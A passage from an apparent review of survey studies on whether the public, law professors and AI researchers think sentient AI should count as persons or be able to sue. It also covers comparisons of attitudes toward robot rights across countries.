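Participants wanted to protect corporations the least, but two-thirds still thought corporations should be able to sue. People evidently don't reserve the right to sue for groups they like. That may be why politics affected views on personhood but not on the right to sue. It also suggests that appeals to sympathy may do little to win support for an AI's right to sue.

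### Lay people and law professors

Law professors were much less likely than the public to count AI as persons. A third of the public counted some sentient AI as persons, compared with just over 6% of the US law professors asked about artificially intelligent beings. The two groups look almost identical on standing. 35% of the public thought sentient AI should be able to sue, and just over a third of law professors across the English-speaking world saw a reasonable legal basis for it.

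The similar percentages for the public and the professors on standing are probably a coincidence, because the two groups answered different questions. The public said what the law *should* allow, while the professors judged what existing law could support. A professor might see a sound legal argument for standing but hope that courts reject it, and a member of the public might want to change the law without knowing what it says. Martínez and Winter instead take the similarity as a sign that ordinary intuitions match the legal position well.

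Martínez and Winter consider two explanations for the gap on personhood. The questions may have led people to different answers, or lawyers and lay people may understand "person" differently. They favor the second, because the two groups also gave very different answers about other entities, even though the questions were worded almost identically.

A corporation is a standard example of a legal person, but only 54% of the public counted any corporations as persons, compared with 75% for unions. Many participants must therefore have been using "person" in an everyday or moral sense, or objecting to the law as it stands. For AI, though, only the public's question specified sentience, so this difference in wording may explain some of the gap.

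These answers are also relevant to the cards that Lima and colleagues used to tell people about non-human rights-holders. Nearly half of the public hesitated to call any corporation a person, so many people may not know that companies already have legal personhood. But the survey did not test participants' knowledge of the law, and some may have known about corporate personhood and disliked it.

AI researchers are another expert group with no special knowledge of the law. In the 2024 survey, their forecasts resembled the public's, but they were less opposed to creating AI with subjective experience. 17% of researchers thought developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 41% of the public. People who oppose building sentient machines may also see little point in planning rights for them, although the survey did not test this.

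### Countries outside the United States

Nearly all the detailed figures come from the United States. Martínez and Winter cite earlier surveys in which only a minority of people in Japan, China and Thailand favoured any kind of legal rights for robots. That matches the American pattern, but ranking the countries would require surveys with the same questions and samples.

In the two papers by De Graaf and colleagues, adding 239 people from Europe and Asia to the 200 Americans hardly changed average support for either group of rights. The combined figures imply that the Europeans and Asians together averaged about 4.9 for rights such as maintenance and protection from abuse, compared with 5.11 for the Americans, and about 3.5 for sociopolitical rights, compared with 3.43.

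This suggests that the preference for maintenance and protection over political power is not specific to the United States. But the two papers grouped the rights slightly differently, the surveys took place a year apart, and an average across two continents could hide large differences between countries, such as opposite views among Japanese and German participants that could cancel out.
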